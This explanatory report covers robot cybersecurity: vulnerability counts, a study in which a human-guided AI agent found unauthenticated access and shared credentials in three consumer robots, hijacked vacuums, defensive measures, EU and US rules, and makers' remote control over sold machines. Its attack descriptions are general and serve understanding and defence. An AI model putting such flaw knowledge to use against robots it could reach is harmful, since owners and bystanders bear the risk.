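At least 40 of the 255 records must both need no login and have no confirmed fix, because the totals in the first two rows, 167 and 128, add up to 40 more than 255. The published totals don't show whether any of these weaknesses could also injure someone.

Some flaws without a confirmed fix may still have been repaired, possibly including the Bluetooth flaws in the G1 EDU. In AI software, 90% of flaws have a confirmed fix. Some of the gap between robots and AI software may exist because anyone can look up a change to open-source code, while a robot maker may send out an update without listing what it repairs.

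The group used its own judgement to identify the 81 safety records, and it stresses that they are not proven attacks. One record may cover a research robot with a few dozen owners, and another a vacuum in hundreds of thousands of homes, so the records don't mean that a third of robots are dangerous.

The people behind the database have a commercial interest in the subject. CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the group's own entry on a site that lists hacking contests, names its organisers as the researchers behind LAB R7 at VicOne, a Trend Micro subsidiary that sells security testing to robot makers. At DEF CON in August, VicOne ran a contest in which 16 teams attacked robot systems under controlled conditions. VicOne (2026) reports that between them the teams solved nearly every core challenge at least once. This is poor evidence about robots on sale, because contest organisers normally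 make sure that most challenges can be solved. VicOne announced the result alongside a free testing tool and a description of its paid product.

### Why the number of known flaws depends on who is looking

A flaw enters a database only after somebody has found and reported it, so a robot with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have examined it. Unitree has many entries, yet the researchers who broke into its G1 thought the G1's security architecture was the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

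An older list suggests how strong this effect can be. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, announced a collection of more than 280 flaws and counted 236 weaknesses in ROS 2 alone. If the 236 are part of the larger total, as they seem to be, ROS 2 accounted for more than four-fifths of the list. Alias Robotics contributes to ROS 2 and gave it its own section in the database, so the most likely reason is that the company knew this software well and looked there first.

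In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a discussion of that announcement on the Open Robotics forum, Joe argued that the US national database listed few robot flaws because people had not submitted them. His own team had submitted three that year.

Some researchers now choose not to request CVE numbers for the flaws they find, so counts of robot flaws based on those numbers are incomplete. Alias Robotics and its partners decided against requesting them for the 38 flaws they published in March 2026, because they think the CVE system does more for researchers' reputations than for repairs.

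The count can also rise even if robots haven't changed. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of all kinds of software flaws doubled in 2026, and AI tools are finding some of them. A steep rise in robot entries next year would therefore be weak evidence that robots had become less secure.

To measure how common the flaws are, researchers would have to pick robots at random from those on sale and examine each one equally thoroughly. Nobody appears to have done this. The March 2026 study comes a little closer than a database, because its researchers examined three complete products and reported what they found in each.

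### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

In that study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics worked with Lucas Apa of IOActive, another security company. They tested Hookii's Neomow lawnmower, HOBOT's S7 Pro window cleaner and the Hypershell X, a motorized exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. An AI agent called CAI did much of the work. The researchers gave it only each product's name and access to the robot, with no manuals or earlier research. It looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks. People guided it throughout and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers.

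The study lists 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers rated 16 as critical, 14 as high, 6 as medium and 2 as low.

The lawnmower had the widest exposure. A debugging service on the local network gave CAI root access without a login. On the robot, CAI found a login for Hookii's message broker that every mower shared. The broker's administration page, which still had its default password, listed 267 connected mowers. CAI confirmed that it could publish commands to any of them, although the study does not describe it driving anyone else's. Putting the mower on a separate Wi-Fi network would not isolate it, because it also has its own mobile-data connection that no documented setting turns off.

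The exoskeleton accepted a Bluetooth connection from any device in range. The code for its app contained 177 commands, including some that control the motors. The researchers also found a password that opened the company's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails.

The researchers sent the window-cleaning robot 16 commands without authentication, including ones for movement, motors and a factory reset. They conclude that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot is clinging to a window, but they don't report making one fall. The robot's update service also accepted data without checking a signature, though the researchers tried this only with harmless test data.

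The total of 38 includes six weaker entries. The researchers found two possible faults in the exoskeleton by reading its code, one of which might reverse a motor setting, but had no working test for either. They inferred an unlocked debugging port on the window cleaner from the chip's usual settings. They once saw data from another company's air conditioner leak through a cloud service but could not reproduce the leak. The other two entries concern privacy law and have no severity score. All 16 critical flaws are among the remaining 32, though one of those also came from code analysis and another is a set of database passwords that the researchers never tried.

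The study is strong evidence that these three products lacked basic protections, but three is a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked the products at random, finding critical flaws in all three would support only the conclusion that more than about a third of consumer robots have such flaws. If fewer than about 37% did, the chance of finding them in all three would be less than 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05). The study does not describe a random choice, and researchers may prefer products that look easy to break.

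### The same failings in 2017 and 2026

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), written by Apa, compares these results with a survey he and Cesar Cerrudo did in 2017. They found nearly 50 flaws in over a dozen robots from companies including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH. Some network services required no login, some communications were unencrypted, and some updates were unsigned. Apa judges that the same kinds of flaw persist, and that none of the three robots in the new study had the basic protections he recommended nine years earlier.

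The 2017 study found about 4 flaws per robot and the 2026 study found almost 13, but the increase may not mean that robots have become less secure, because the studies covered different types of robot from different makers and the second team had better tools. The kinds of flaw are a better guide than the numbers. A missing login was already a well-understood mistake in 2017, yet the Vision 60 and the Go2, which cost much more than window cleaners, still have this flaw. Other makers avoid it, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot, so technical difficulty is not the reason it persists.

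Makers' responses have not improved much either. In 2017, four of six companies replied to the researchers, and two of those promised repairs they never delivered. In 2026, Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Unitree, by contrast, now pays researchers who report flaws.

IOActive ends its article by offering its services, and Alias Robotics develops both CAI and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System, so both companies gain if robot makers are worried. This is no reason to doubt that the lawnmower's debugging port was open, since anyone with the same model could check. But the researchers assigned the severity ratings themselves, so those call for caution, as do vivid details. For example, IOActive writes that an attacker could command the exoskeleton from 70 metres away, but the study gives that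 distance for the window cleaner, based on its radio module's data sheet rather than a test.

### How much skill AI replaces

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that robots used to be protected because few people understood them, and that AI has removed this protection. They claim in their summary that CAI found flaws that would once have taken months of specialised research, but they estimate that experts would have needed only 33 hours for the same work. CAI took about 7 hours in total, which makes it nearly five times as fast. A separate team of people examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. None of these times come from a controlled comparison.

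The study also doesn't test whether a beginner could do this, because security researchers guided the agent. Sammy Azdoufal's experience with the DJI vacuums is better evidence on that point, because he relied on an AI coding assistant and wasn't looking for a flaw.

Some attacks require little expertise even without AI. GCVE, a European catalogue of security flaws, has a 2020 record for warehouse robots made by MiR. Their wireless interface had default usernames and passwords printed in MiR's user guides, and according to the record, "entry-level attackers" could take control. AI makes less difference to an attack like this than to one like UniBLEed, where somebody had to find a memory error and work out how to exploit it.

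AI may matter most after a flaw becomes public. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI systems turned published descriptions of flaws into working attacks at an average cost of $2.77 each. When a maker takes months to repair a published flaw, that low cost lets many more people exploit it before the repair. The security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published attacks and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. The amount of working attack code is growing, but by less than these counts suggest. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake attacks written by AI are now common, and that the most common reason his team rejects a submission is that it contains no attack code.

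AI models have kept improving since the March study, and defenders can use them too. A maker could have run an agent like CAI on its own lawnmower before selling it and found the open debugging port within hours.

### Malicious cases

In October 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities that May. A lawyer in Minnesota saw in his app that a stranger was using his vacuum's camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the machine, but it soon began to move again and broadcast racist insults in front of his family. In Los Angeles, another vacuum chased its owner's dog.

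Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other services in case people have reused them. A PIN also protected the camera, but researchers had already shown that intruders could bypass it. The intruders frightened people and invaded their privacy, and they did not need to discover a new weakness to do so.

The lawnmower study contains a possible second case. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an outside computer had been connected to Hookii's broker for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The computer used a Slovenian internet provider and may have belonged to a contractor, another researcher or an intruder, but they did not establish which. The mowers were sending their GPS positions through that broker every 30 seconds, and owners would have had no way of noticing if a stranger was collecting the positions.

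Criminals could make money by disabling robots, because a business that depends on them may pay to get them working again. In a controlled demonstration in 2018, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with ransomware that disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset. Researchers have since demonstrated fleet-wide flaws in vacuums and in the 68,000 talking robots that TechSpot reported on.

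Government records are little help in judging how often real attacks happen. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws it knows attackers have used. *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects published flaws in ROS, lists 33 since 2020. Public attack code exists for 22 of them, and none of the 33 is in CISA's catalogue. But the catalogue contains fewer than 1% of all published flaws, so even if attackers were as likely to use a ROS flaw as any other, there would be at least a 70% chance of finding none of the 33 there.

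### Injuries, and what under-reporting could hide

Neither Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nor IOActive cites a case of a hacked robot injuring somebody, although both warn that it could happen. IOActive mentions a woman who died when an industrial robot restarted at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, but only as an example of what a deliberate attack could also cause. A confirmed injury from a hack would have been the best evidence these companies could offer, so they probably knew of none in spring 2026. In Ukraine, however, both armies routinely jam each other's drones and feed them false signals, and an armed drone that has gone off course can kill people nobody was aiming at.

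Outside war, the lack of recorded injuries from hacked robots is weaker evidence that nobody has been hurt than a lack of recorded dog bites would be, because a hack is harder to confirm. An investigator must first suspect an intruder, when a worn part or a software fault will usually look more likely. The robot must have kept records that the intruder did not erase. The company that owns it must then be willing to publish the result, even though it could lose customers.

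If only one injury in ten were ever confirmed, there would be about a 35% chance that ten injuries had produced no confirmed cases (0.9 to the tenth power). With 30 injuries, the chance would fall to about 4%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but under that assumption, a lack of confirmed cases is compatible with a handful of injuries and hard to reconcile with dozens.

Some harms are much easier to hide than others. When Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan, police received calls almost at once, so people would notice an attack that froze a fleet or sent it into crowds, though its cause might stay hidden. But a victim may not notice, and so not report, someone watching through a home robot's camera or making a factory arm weld slightly off its line.

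## What protects a robot, and what must its maker do by law?

Most of the takeovers described so far succeeded because the maker had left out a protection that phones and banking apps have had for years. No single protection is enough, and each adds expense, delay or inconvenience. They appear below in roughly the order an intruder would meet them.

### Device identities and authenticated commands

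A maker can give each robot its own secret in the factory, ideally stored in a chip that never releases it. An intruder who extracts one robot's secret can then use it only on that robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the lawnmowers that shared one login as the reason separate credentials are essential.

The secret also has to be hard to guess or look up. Anyone could work out a Hypershell exoskeleton's identity number from the Bluetooth address it broadcasts, and the maker's server gave the exoskeleton's pairing secret to any logged-in user who asked. Separate identities don't help if the server never checks who owns which robot, as with the Shark vacuums. To give each robot its own identity, the maker has to add a step to its production line and keep a record of every identity. A workshop that replaces a robot's main circuit board will need the maker to issue a new identity.

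Once a robot and its controller share a secret, they can use it to authenticate commands. The controller computes a code from the command and the secret, and sends the code with the command. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each command should also contain a number that increases every time, so that the robot can reject a valid command that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

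HOBOT's window cleaner checked each command against a single byte that anyone could calculate, because the calculation used no secret. Even a random guess would be right once in 256 tries, compared with once in about 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit code that depends on a secret. The robot also carried out a command again when the researchers resent it.

Command authentication would have stopped an intruder from disconnecting the Vision 60's operator and driving the robot. It does not stop commands sent by someone with a stolen password or by a planning model compromised by prompt injection, because those commands carry valid codes. It also does not prevent jamming.

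Delay is rarely a good reason to leave this protection out. According to Sabouri, a person driving a four-legged robot with a handheld controller can accept a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds, and computing a code normally takes far less than one millisecond. Inconvenience is a bigger problem, because a nurse without an account cannot move a robot that is blocking a hospital door.

### Encrypted messages and separate networks

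ROS 2's optional security features protect messages between a robot's planner, cameras and motor controllers in the same way. They keep out strangers on the Wi-Fi, but they have weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite one study that found design flaws in SROS2, the tools for setting up these features. They cite another in which attackers used a compromised software supplier to steal a self-driving vehicle's stored keys and interfere with its control.

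Delay matters more here than on the link to the operator. Sabouri estimates that a delay of more than 1 millisecond in the control loop can make an industrial arm unstable. The limit is about 10 milliseconds for a four-legged robot and 500 for a wheeled one. Suppose encrypting and checking a message takes 0.05 milliseconds, and each cycle of an arm's control loop depends on four messages in a row. This work then takes 0.2 milliseconds per cycle, a fifth of the time available. A designer may reasonably leave the fastest messages unencrypted, on a cable that nothing else can reach.

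That requires separate networks. The maker puts the motor controllers on their own cable and connects it to the rest of the robot through a gateway, a small computer that passes only a short list of permitted messages, such as a walking speed, and blocks everything else, including new programs. Owners can also keep robots on a separate Wi-Fi network from their laptops and phones.

An intruder who takes over the gateway can still send anything on the permitted list, which may be enough to walk the robot down a staircase. The gateway also can't block traffic on connections that bypass it, such as the mobile-data link in Hookii's lawnmower. The gateway adds to the robot's price, and engineers can no longer plug in a laptop and see everything the robot is doing.

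### Signed updates

An intruder who has got this far will often try to install altered software, which can survive a restart. A robot that accepts only updates signed with the maker's key will reject that software. Hypershell protected its updates with only a checksum, a number computed from a file to reveal accidental damage. Anyone who alters the file can compute a matching checksum, but needs the maker's key to produce a valid signature.

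A signed update can still contain mistakes, because the signature only shows where it came from. An intruder might install an old version that the maker signed and that has a known flaw, so robots should also block the installation of earlier versions. If somebody steals the signing key, the robot will accept the thief's updates too. This protection also takes away owners' power to change their own robots' software, and if a maker goes bankrupt and its key is lost, nobody else can issue a fix.

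In late 2026, officials warned about the security of current encryption. Makers of robots that will work for 15 years should therefore make sure they can replace the signature method before anyone learns to forge signatures.

### Stops and limits that software cannot override

If other protections fail, a physical limit can still prevent an injury. An emergency stop with its own wiring cuts power to the motors whatever the software is doing. A maker can also fit motors too weak to crush a hand, or gears that keep the robot slow. Slowing a 50-kilogram robot from 3 metres a second to 1 cuts the energy of a collision from 225 joules to 25.

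These limits work whether an intruder, an adversarial patch or a worn sensor caused the movement. They don't prevent a stranger from watching through the camera, or a weld from being 2 millimetres out of place. Somebody also has to be close enough to press the stop button. A wireless button avoids that problem, but its signal must also be authenticated. Cutting the power may also make a walking robot fall on the person next to it.

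Physical limits can be the most expensive protection because they apply every working day. A warehouse that cuts its robots' speed to a third may need up to three times as many robots.

### Why robots are harder to patch than phones

A factory may keep a robot for ten or fifteen years, while people usually replace a phone after a few. By then, much of the robot's software will have lost support. Support for the G1's version of ROS 2 ended before the robot went on sale. A phone can install an update overnight, but a faulty update is more serious on a robot. If a new version slightly changes the timing of an arm's movements, the arm may drop what it is carrying, so a careful operator stops work and tries the update on a few robots first.

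Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that in Europe, anyone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not foresee takes on all the duties of a manufacturer, including a full new safety assessment, if the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A maker can allow for security updates in its original assessment, so repairing a robot's Bluetooth software need not require a new one. But an owner whose maker has disappeared would take on a heavy legal burden by rewriting the software that moves the robot's arms.

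Some makers, like Hypershell, won't accept reports of flaws. IOActive saw one flaw repaired more than a year after the 2017 survey. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a review that found makers often leave known flaws unfixed for years because securing robots is complicated and expensive.

They propose putting AI agents in charge of defence, able to write and install patches in real time. That could work well for closing a forgotten debugging service or replacing a shared password. It is much less attractive for the software that keeps a humanoid upright, because no safety engineer would have examined the version running on the robot.

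### What machine-checked proofs cover

Makers would need fewer patches if they could show in advance that their software lacked certain flaws. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried. A computer can check each step of the proof.

Such proofs used to take too long to write for most products. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI has made such proofs much faster to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

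To prove that no input could cause a memory error in the G1's Wi-Fi set-up code, Unitree would have had to remove the error that UniBLEed exploited. That proof would not have ruled out UniPwn, which did not rely on a memory error. To rule out UniPwn, somebody would first have had to think of the right property to prove, for example that nothing typed into the Wi-Fi password field can ever run as a program.

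Proofs about software also leave out much of what can go wrong in a physical machine. A program that measures distance accepts a false laser reading as valid input. An engineer might prove that a controller never requests more than 1 metre a second, but a robot with worn brakes could still roll down a ramp faster than that. For the learned model, there may be nothing precise to prove, because nobody can write an exact definition of what a person looks like in a camera image. A proof also doesn't stop a thief from logging in with a stolen password.

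### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that connect to a network or another device, including most robots. It excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, and products made solely for defence.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, robots must go on sale with no known exploitable flaws, have secure default settings and keep out unauthorised users. According to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the maker must assess the product, put the CE mark on it to declare that it complies, and keep the technical documents for at least ten years. Most makers may do the assessment themselves.

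The maker must also document flaws and supply free security updates during a support period, according to Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers*. This period is normally at least five years and should reflect how long people will use the product. Makers choose the length themselves, so anyone buying a robot expected to last 15 years should check the support period first.

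Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Severe security incidents follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due within a month.

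Older robots get much less protection. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products already on the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The exception is the reporting duty, which also covers old products, even ones the maker no longer supports. A maker can therefore be legally required to tell the authorities that intruders are using a flaw in an old robot, even though the Act doesn't require the maker to fix it.

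The Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027, and extends safety law to deliberate interference. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and makers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also record changes to that software, which would help an investigator determine whether an intruder or a worn part caused a failure.

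In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for the Regulation's security requirements to start in December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act's. They argued that two sets of security rules starting less than a year apart would be unmanageable, especially for small companies that still had to hire or train experts. IBF Solutions notes that the technical standard on protection against corruption was also late. But a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that the EU kept the January 2027 start date when it amended the Regulation in July 2026, and the EU does not appear to have delayed the security requirements separately since.

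The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*. For machines, the EU will add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). These will cover, for example, a vision system that detects people so that a robot can stop. Until then, such a system must meet the Regulation's general safety requirements.

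### American rules on foreign-made robots

The United States appears to have no federal law that requires secure design for robots in general. Its main measures concern where a robot comes from.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, and products on that list cannot get new authorisations. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer" the robots.

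The listing covers networked robots that move over the ground and weigh more than 2 kilograms, including any docking station, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Fixed factory arms and medical devices are exempt. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost. Standard commercial products only need to be manufactured there. Neither condition concerns the robot's software. The rule applies regardless of the maker's nationality, so an American company that builds its robots in Germany needs an exemption, although observers widely understand the rule as aimed at China.

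The Department of War can grant exemptions. Applicants must disclose their owners and components and present a plan to move production to the United States. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that the first exemptions for robots went to four Husqvarna lawnmowers in September. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel obtained a waiver for foreign-made factory robots in October.

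Models the FCC had already authorised may stay on sale, and owners may keep their robots. According to an FCC fact sheet, the listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or federal agencies' use of such robots.

Without a waiver, the listing would also have blocked security patches. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2025, makers may not modify a listed device, even one authorised earlier, and a software update can count as a modification. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the same day as the listing, therefore allows, until at least 1 January 2029, updates that protect consumers. The equivalent waiver for drones had come a month after their listing. According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, hardware changes still need separate permission, so a maker that wanted to add a security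 chip to an existing model would have to apply.

The FCC listed foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025. Companies may still sell models authorised before then, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. By July 2026, however, the FCC had proposed ending imports of approved foreign drones that it considers "military-grade", according to the law firm Pillsbury. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule extends to connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030.

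Congress has considered going further, but none of the following bills appears to have become law by early December 2026:

- The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", including humanoids, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. It would close the gap that the FCC left for federal agencies.
- The GUARD Act would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. Those with unacceptable risks would go on the Covered List, and so would any that nobody had reviewed within a year, as House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements* explains.
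- The House version of the annual defence bill would ban the US military from using Chinese-made humanoids, Chen reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. The ban can take effect only if the final law includes it.

### UniPwn as a test case

European law tells makers how secure a robot must be, whoever builds it. The American measures keep certain robots out, however secure they are. Suppose each had applied in full before Unitree began selling the four models that UniPwn affected:

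| Law, rule or bill | Would Unitree have had to prevent or repair the flaws? | Could people still have bought the robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, if the robots complied |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably, because an intruder could alter safety software | Yes, if the robots complied |
| FCC listing | No | Not in the United States, without an exemption |
| GUARD Act | No | In the United States, only if a review cleared them |
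| American Security Robotics Act | No | Yes, except for federal agencies |
| House ban on military use | No | Yes, except for the US military's purchases of humanoids |

The American rules on drones and cars would not have applied to any of the four.

Every robot shared the same key, and anybody who had it could pass the identity check. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep out unauthorised users. Unitree might still have sold the robots, since it would probably have assessed their compliance itself. The Act would have made more difference after the researchers reported the flaw in May 2025, because it requires makers to accept such reports and repair flaws without delay. When Unitree indicated that a fix might take years, a European regulator would have had grounds to order the robots off the market.

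The Act gives much less protection to people who already own one of these robots, because it mostly does not cover robots on the market before December 2027. The reporting duty now in force would have covered UniPwn only if Unitree had learned that somebody was using it in a real attack.

An import ban in force early enough would have protected American buyers from UniPwn, but not the police in Nottinghamshire, who were testing a Go2. A ban also does not fix the same mistakes in American robots. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 has a control page that requires no login, and if the company builds the robot in the United States, the FCC listing does not cover it.

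The better argument for exclusion is that a maker might misuse its own robots. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*, the GUARD Act's sponsors say that Chinese robots contain backdoors for espionage. UniPwn is weak evidence for this because it looks like carelessness. Sabouri describes a remote-access service that is closer to what the sponsors claim. It kept Unitree robots connected to the maker's servers and could have let somebody access them without the operator's knowledge. Secure-design rules offer limited protection against a maker that wants to misuse its robots, or whose government orders it to, because the maker can sign a harmful update as easily as a useful one.

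The FCC listing does not solve that problem for robots already in the country. Their owners need Unitree's updates to fix flaws like UniPwn, and the waiver that lets them receive those updates also leaves Unitree able to change what the robots do.

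## Who controls a robot that nobody has hacked?

Unitree's power over robots it has already sold is normal for the industry. Even a robot with its own keys, signed updates and no known flaws will carry out commands from whoever holds the right key. The key holder is usually the maker, whose interests may differ from the owner's.

### What a maker can do after the sale

Makers of connected robots can often collect data from them, change their behaviour with an update, withdraw a cloud service they need, or disable them remotely.

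In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. American safety regulators had raised the problem, and Tesla removed the behaviour over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Most people would call this a good use of Tesla's control over the cars, but Tesla could also send an update that adds a behaviour owners don't want.

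A maker can also disable a robot without meaning to. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800. Moxie's conversation depended on a language model in the cloud, so when the company ran out of money in December 2024, it told parents that the robot would soon stop working. Embodied then released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home. Owners without those skills, or whose robot's maker closed without releasing such software, would be left with a robot that could not talk.

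### What the Unitree G1 sends home

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of data leaving a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes to an outside server. The report gave the battery's state, the torque and temperature of every joint, the robot's tilt, the load on its computer and which functions were switched on. The researchers found that the owner was neither notified nor asked for consent.

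At that rate, a G1 sends 288 reports a day, totaling about 1.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. A maker has ordinary reasons to want this data, since a joint that runs hot may be about to fail. But the same reports could also show when a household gets up or when a factory is running.

The researchers did not confirm that sound, video or maps left the robot. They saw the microphones, camera and laser scanner sending data around its internal network and found software for streaming video to the cloud, but they write in their shorter paper that their inspection was too limited to show whether any of this data went out. Mayoral-Vilches writes in the abstract of his longer report that the data sent to outside servers did include audio and video. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* presents this as a finding from the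 captured samples. Since the shorter paper summarises the longer report and has the same lead researcher, its more cautious account is probably the better guide to what the team measured.

The paper reports traffic of about 1.03 megabits a second on the main connection during the recording, over 8,000 times what the five-minute reports would need. This leaves room for suspicion that the connection carried something the researchers did not decode, but the figure may also be a brief peak or a mistake.

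Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported their findings to Unitree before publishing them. Unitree promised security fixes later that month, but it does not appear to have explained publicly what it does with the data. The researchers argue that the transfers break European privacy law. Their argument is more convincing for a robot in a home than for one in a laboratory, where joint temperatures may reveal nothing about any person.

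### Could Yutong stop Oslo's buses?

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to keep them isolated. They were a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Yutong's link to its bus is much like a robot maker's link to its robot, although neither bus is an AI-controlled robot.

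The Yutong bus could receive updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong had access to its bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Yutong could not watch passengers through them.

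In the test, Ruter found a route to the buses' power supply, but it does not report that anyone stopped a bus through it. Fortune (2025) slightly overstated this result by reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely.

Yutong told a German newspaper that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that the bus's communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that these affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Ruter had not claimed that Yutong could steer a bus. The two disagree about the power supply, and losing power would stop a bus even if nobody could steer it remotely.

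RSIS (2026) reports that a British inquiry ended in January 2026 and found, as Ruter had, that remote disabling was technically possible. By June the government regarded the risk as managed. About 600 of England's 30,000 buses are Yutongs, and workshops install their updates on site, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a government letter. This is reassuring about current practice, but a company could change how it installs updates more easily than it could add a connection to a bus built without one.

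Ruter chose a technical remedy. It can block the only route between the outside world and the bus's critical systems, or hold back an update and inspect it first. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as they gain driver assistance and autonomy and their systems become more closely connected. Blocking the connection would stop a driverless bus that needs its maker's cloud service to operate.

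Sustainable Bus attributes the risk to over-the-air updates rather than to China, since other new models, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, also have them. That is right about the technology, but the maker's country still matters to a buyer who worries about which government could give the maker orders.

### The stolen tractors of Melitopol

In the spring of 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported in May that some of the machines had travelled over 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely.

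This is stronger evidence of remote disabling than the Yutong test, because the machines reportedly would not run. But it comes from a single CNN report, which relied on an unnamed Ukrainian contact and did not establish whether the dealer or Deere sent the command. Locking the machines also didn't bring them back. CNN's contact said the thieves were looking for someone who could bypass the lock, and could have sold the machines for parts if that failed.

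The lock worked on the thieves because someone far away could overrule the driver, and it would have worked just as well on a farmer who had paid for the machine.

### The Newag trains

A maker can also disable a machine without a remote connection, by programming it in advance to stop under certain conditions. Security researchers accuse the Polish train maker Newag of doing this, but Newag denies it.

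In 2021 Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland, wanted a major overhaul of 11 Newag trains. Newag bid for the work, but the railway chose an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, on price alone. After SPS serviced the first trains, it could not get them to move. According to RailTarget, the workshop coupled a working train to one of the stranded ones to tow it away, and the working train stopped too. Another train of the same type stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin.

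More than half of the trains were soon out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zlotys a day. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RailTarget reports that the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who got the trains running. In December 2023 they told the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress that they had found hidden conditions in the trains' control software. One kept a train from starting after it had stood still for many days, as trains do during an overhaul. Another compared the train's satellite position with the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors.

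Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) states that the company has never built anything into its trains that was meant to cause breakdowns or stop competitors from servicing them. Newag blames SPS for taking the job without a licence for the control software, and the railway for never buying one. Newag's spokesman has questioned whether the locking code ever existed and hinted that the researchers might have put it there.

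Newag also argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. This argument is weak, since Newag's own timeline shows that it had bid for this contract and lost. Its argument about licences is stronger. European rules give independent garages access to what they need to repair cars, but Newag says there is no equivalent for trains, so a railway has to secure the software and the right to share it when it signs the purchase contract. Koleje Dolnośląskie apparently did not do so, which could explain why SPS lacked the tools to restart a train, but not why there was a list of competitors' addresses.

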